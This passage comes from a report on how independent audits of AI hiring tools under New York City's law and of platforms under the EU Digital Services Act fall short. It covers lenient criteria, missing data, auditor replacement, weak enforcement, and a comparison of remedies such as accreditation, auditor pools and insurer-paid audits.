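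Employers also have a financial reason to consider themselves exempt. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the people suing.

The DSA determines which platforms need an audit, but auditors have left out some of the most important questions. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health or civic debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors gave no opinion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round, because the European Commission was already investigating them. An industry group of audit firms had recommended this, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert thinks the firms also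 feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Incomplete evidence is a reason to qualify an opinion, but giving no opinion leaves the public without an independent view of the platforms that most need one.

### Criteria that make passing easy

New York requires employers to publish impact ratios by race and sex but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selected women at 0.3 times the rate of men would comply with this requirement by publishing that figure, although it might be breaking other laws. The required audit also does not cover age or disability.

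*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 audits the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all reported ratios were above 0.8, but it covered fewer audits and counted individual ratios, of which each audit has many.

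Missing data could hide larger gaps. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If those 500 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for women would be 450 / 1,500 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. An audit can satisfy the law by reporting 0.9 and the number of applicants it left out. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where they could do the calculation, 70% of the ratios might have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data were split among the groups in the same proportions as the rest.

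The DSA has clear criteria for some duties and vague ones for others. Systemic risks have no settled benchmarks, so auditors mostly checked whether platforms had written procedures and followed the required steps. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. Albert describes most of the auditors' opinions on systemic risk as generous.

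The same auditors have been stricter where the duty is specific. For example, platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform has decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on this duty, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Audit firms were willing to criticise paying clients on this duty, so clearer criteria for systemic risks might produce stricter opinions even if platforms continued to choose their auditors.

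### Careless auditors and replaceable ones

Some problems come from the auditors. New York lets them use test data when there is too little data from real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, and others whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such audits may not measure how the tool treats people at all. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, but they could not see unpublished audits, and employers have little reason to publish a failure voluntarily.

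Under the DSA, the clearest warning about choice of auditor comes from X (formerly Twitter). Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic-risk duties, and it did so even though the Commission was investigating X. Albert reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law meant. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, BDO gave no negative opinions on individual duties, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations.

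X may have had other reasons to switch, and some EU rules on financial audit require companies to change auditors periodically. But the other firms could see that the most critical auditor had lost its client after one year. There are also few alternatives, because EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, platforms must themselves verify that their auditor is capable and independent, which is a weak safeguard if a platform wants a lenient auditor.

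The second round's results look better than the first round's. KPMG found that positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages exclude the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, and the second round added four platforms. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

Platforms may have improved, but the reports make this hard to confirm. KPMG found that the reports disclosed testing methods inconsistently, and Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found significant problems in how the first-round auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. Overall opinions are also a poor guide, since 19 of 23 were negative in the second round. If a platform had 40 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would pass them all only about 8% of the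 time (0.94⁴⁰).

### Overseers who missed the problems

Someone outside the audit could have caught some of these faults. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring-tool law, mainly by responding to complaints. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

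The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department overall, with more money and staff under a new commissioner. It is not yet clear how much of this effort will go to hiring tools. Both law firms advise employers and benefit when clients worry about enforcement, but the Comptroller's figures do not depend on the firms' predictions.

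The European Commission wrote in its rules for DSA audits that independent auditors have a special role in assessing compliance early on. But when Albert wrote in December 2025, it had still not said whether auditors may refuse to give an opinion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. Answering this important question would take little effort, and the answer would apply to every audit firm at once.

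### Comparing the remedies

Most proposed remedies change who checks or pays the auditor. They differ in which of the five parts of independence they affect, and most would benefit the people who recommend them.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave unsolved | Who would gain business or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Someone checks auditors' competence and impartiality | The company still chooses and pays | Firms that already have accreditation |
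| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers must understand AI | A certificate covers management, not a model's behaviour | Certification bodies |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Evaluators agree on minimum terms | Developers can hire someone else | The forum's members |
| Public overseer | A board can inspect, fine or ban auditors | The company still chooses and pays | Large firms that can afford the paperwork |
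| Central pool | The company cannot pick or dismiss its auditor | Someone must assign auditors competently | Auditors who now lose work to cheaper rivals |
| Payment by an insurer | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a fault | Harm that never leads to a claim | Insurers |

Accreditation has the most support from audit firms. In September 2026, AI companies agreed to a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. Desai recommends disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. The article discloses that Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, and the firm would have an advantage over newcomers if accreditation became compulsory. The criticism of the accord is still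 sound, because two developers could meet the same commitment with very different audits. However, certification did not stop auditors in Gujarat from falsifying readings.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is an international standard for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which a company controls its AI. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. These requirements could exclude certifiers who know nothing about machine learning. The standard would not have helped much in New York, where the question was how a particular tool treated applicants, because a company can manage its procedures well and still use a biased tool.

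The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of organisations, including METR, that evaluate advanced AI. Its AEF-1 conditions set a minimum for independence, access and transparency. If one evaluator rejects a developer's restrictions, the developer may give access to a more compliant rival instead. That is harder to do if most of the respected evaluators insist on the same terms. The forum's members understand the work well, but they also want continued access to the models, which gives them a reason to set conditions that developers will accept. The terms METR accepted at OpenAI show how much control developers can still obtain.

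Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to oversee the auditors of public companies. Duflo and colleagues describe it as a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. A similar board for AI could have reviewed the New York audits that were based on random scores and punished the auditors. However, the 2002 reform did not change who hires auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. An overseer also needs the right expertise. The New York department lacked it, and missed most of the problems when it read 32 reports.

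A central pool is the only remedy in the table with experimental support, but it was tested together with repeat checks and pay for accuracy. A pool need not be expensive for frontier AI. Auditing five developers would cost $1.5 million to $3 million a year, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited (AAL-1) audit. If each developer had only the $500 million in revenue that brings it under the Illinois law, the higher figure would be 0.12% of their combined revenue. Deciding who assigns the auditors is harder, because a board whose members hoped to work for the developers could favour lenient auditors.

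An insurer that pays for an audit, unlike a developer, wants it to find faults, because the insurer will have to pay for any harm the auditor misses. But insurers care about harm that leads to claims, and a rejected job applicant who never learns that a tool was biased will not make one. A catastrophe could also cost more than an insurer has. Developers may struggle to find a willing insurer, given the moves to exclude AI from policies.

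These remedies work better in combination. For hiring tools, a city could set a minimum standard for data, assign auditors from an accredited list, pay them from a levy on employers and recheck a random sample. Assigning auditors at random is less practical for frontier developers while there are so few auditors. A regulator could instead require a developer to explain publicly why it has replaced an auditor, and let the outgoing auditor respond. X could still have hired BDO under that rule, but FTI could have given its own account.

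### Whether there are enough assessors

Strict independence rules reduce the number of people who can do audits by excluding experts who work for frontier developers or have recently left. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because a team cannot audit a role it does not understand. A small firm could hardly meet that standard when auditing a frontier developer. Desai argues that audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

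Existing schemes have discouragingly few auditors and experts. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors in New York, even though the work there is mostly calculating selection rates. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan, but they have to cover general-purpose AI for the whole Union.

A country could train more people and let auditors from different firms work in one team, although both would take time. It could start repeat checks much sooner, because they need fewer people than full audits. Rechecking a fifth of the 116 New York audits would have meant about 23 repeat checks over 16 months, and auditors would not have known in advance which audits would be rechecked.
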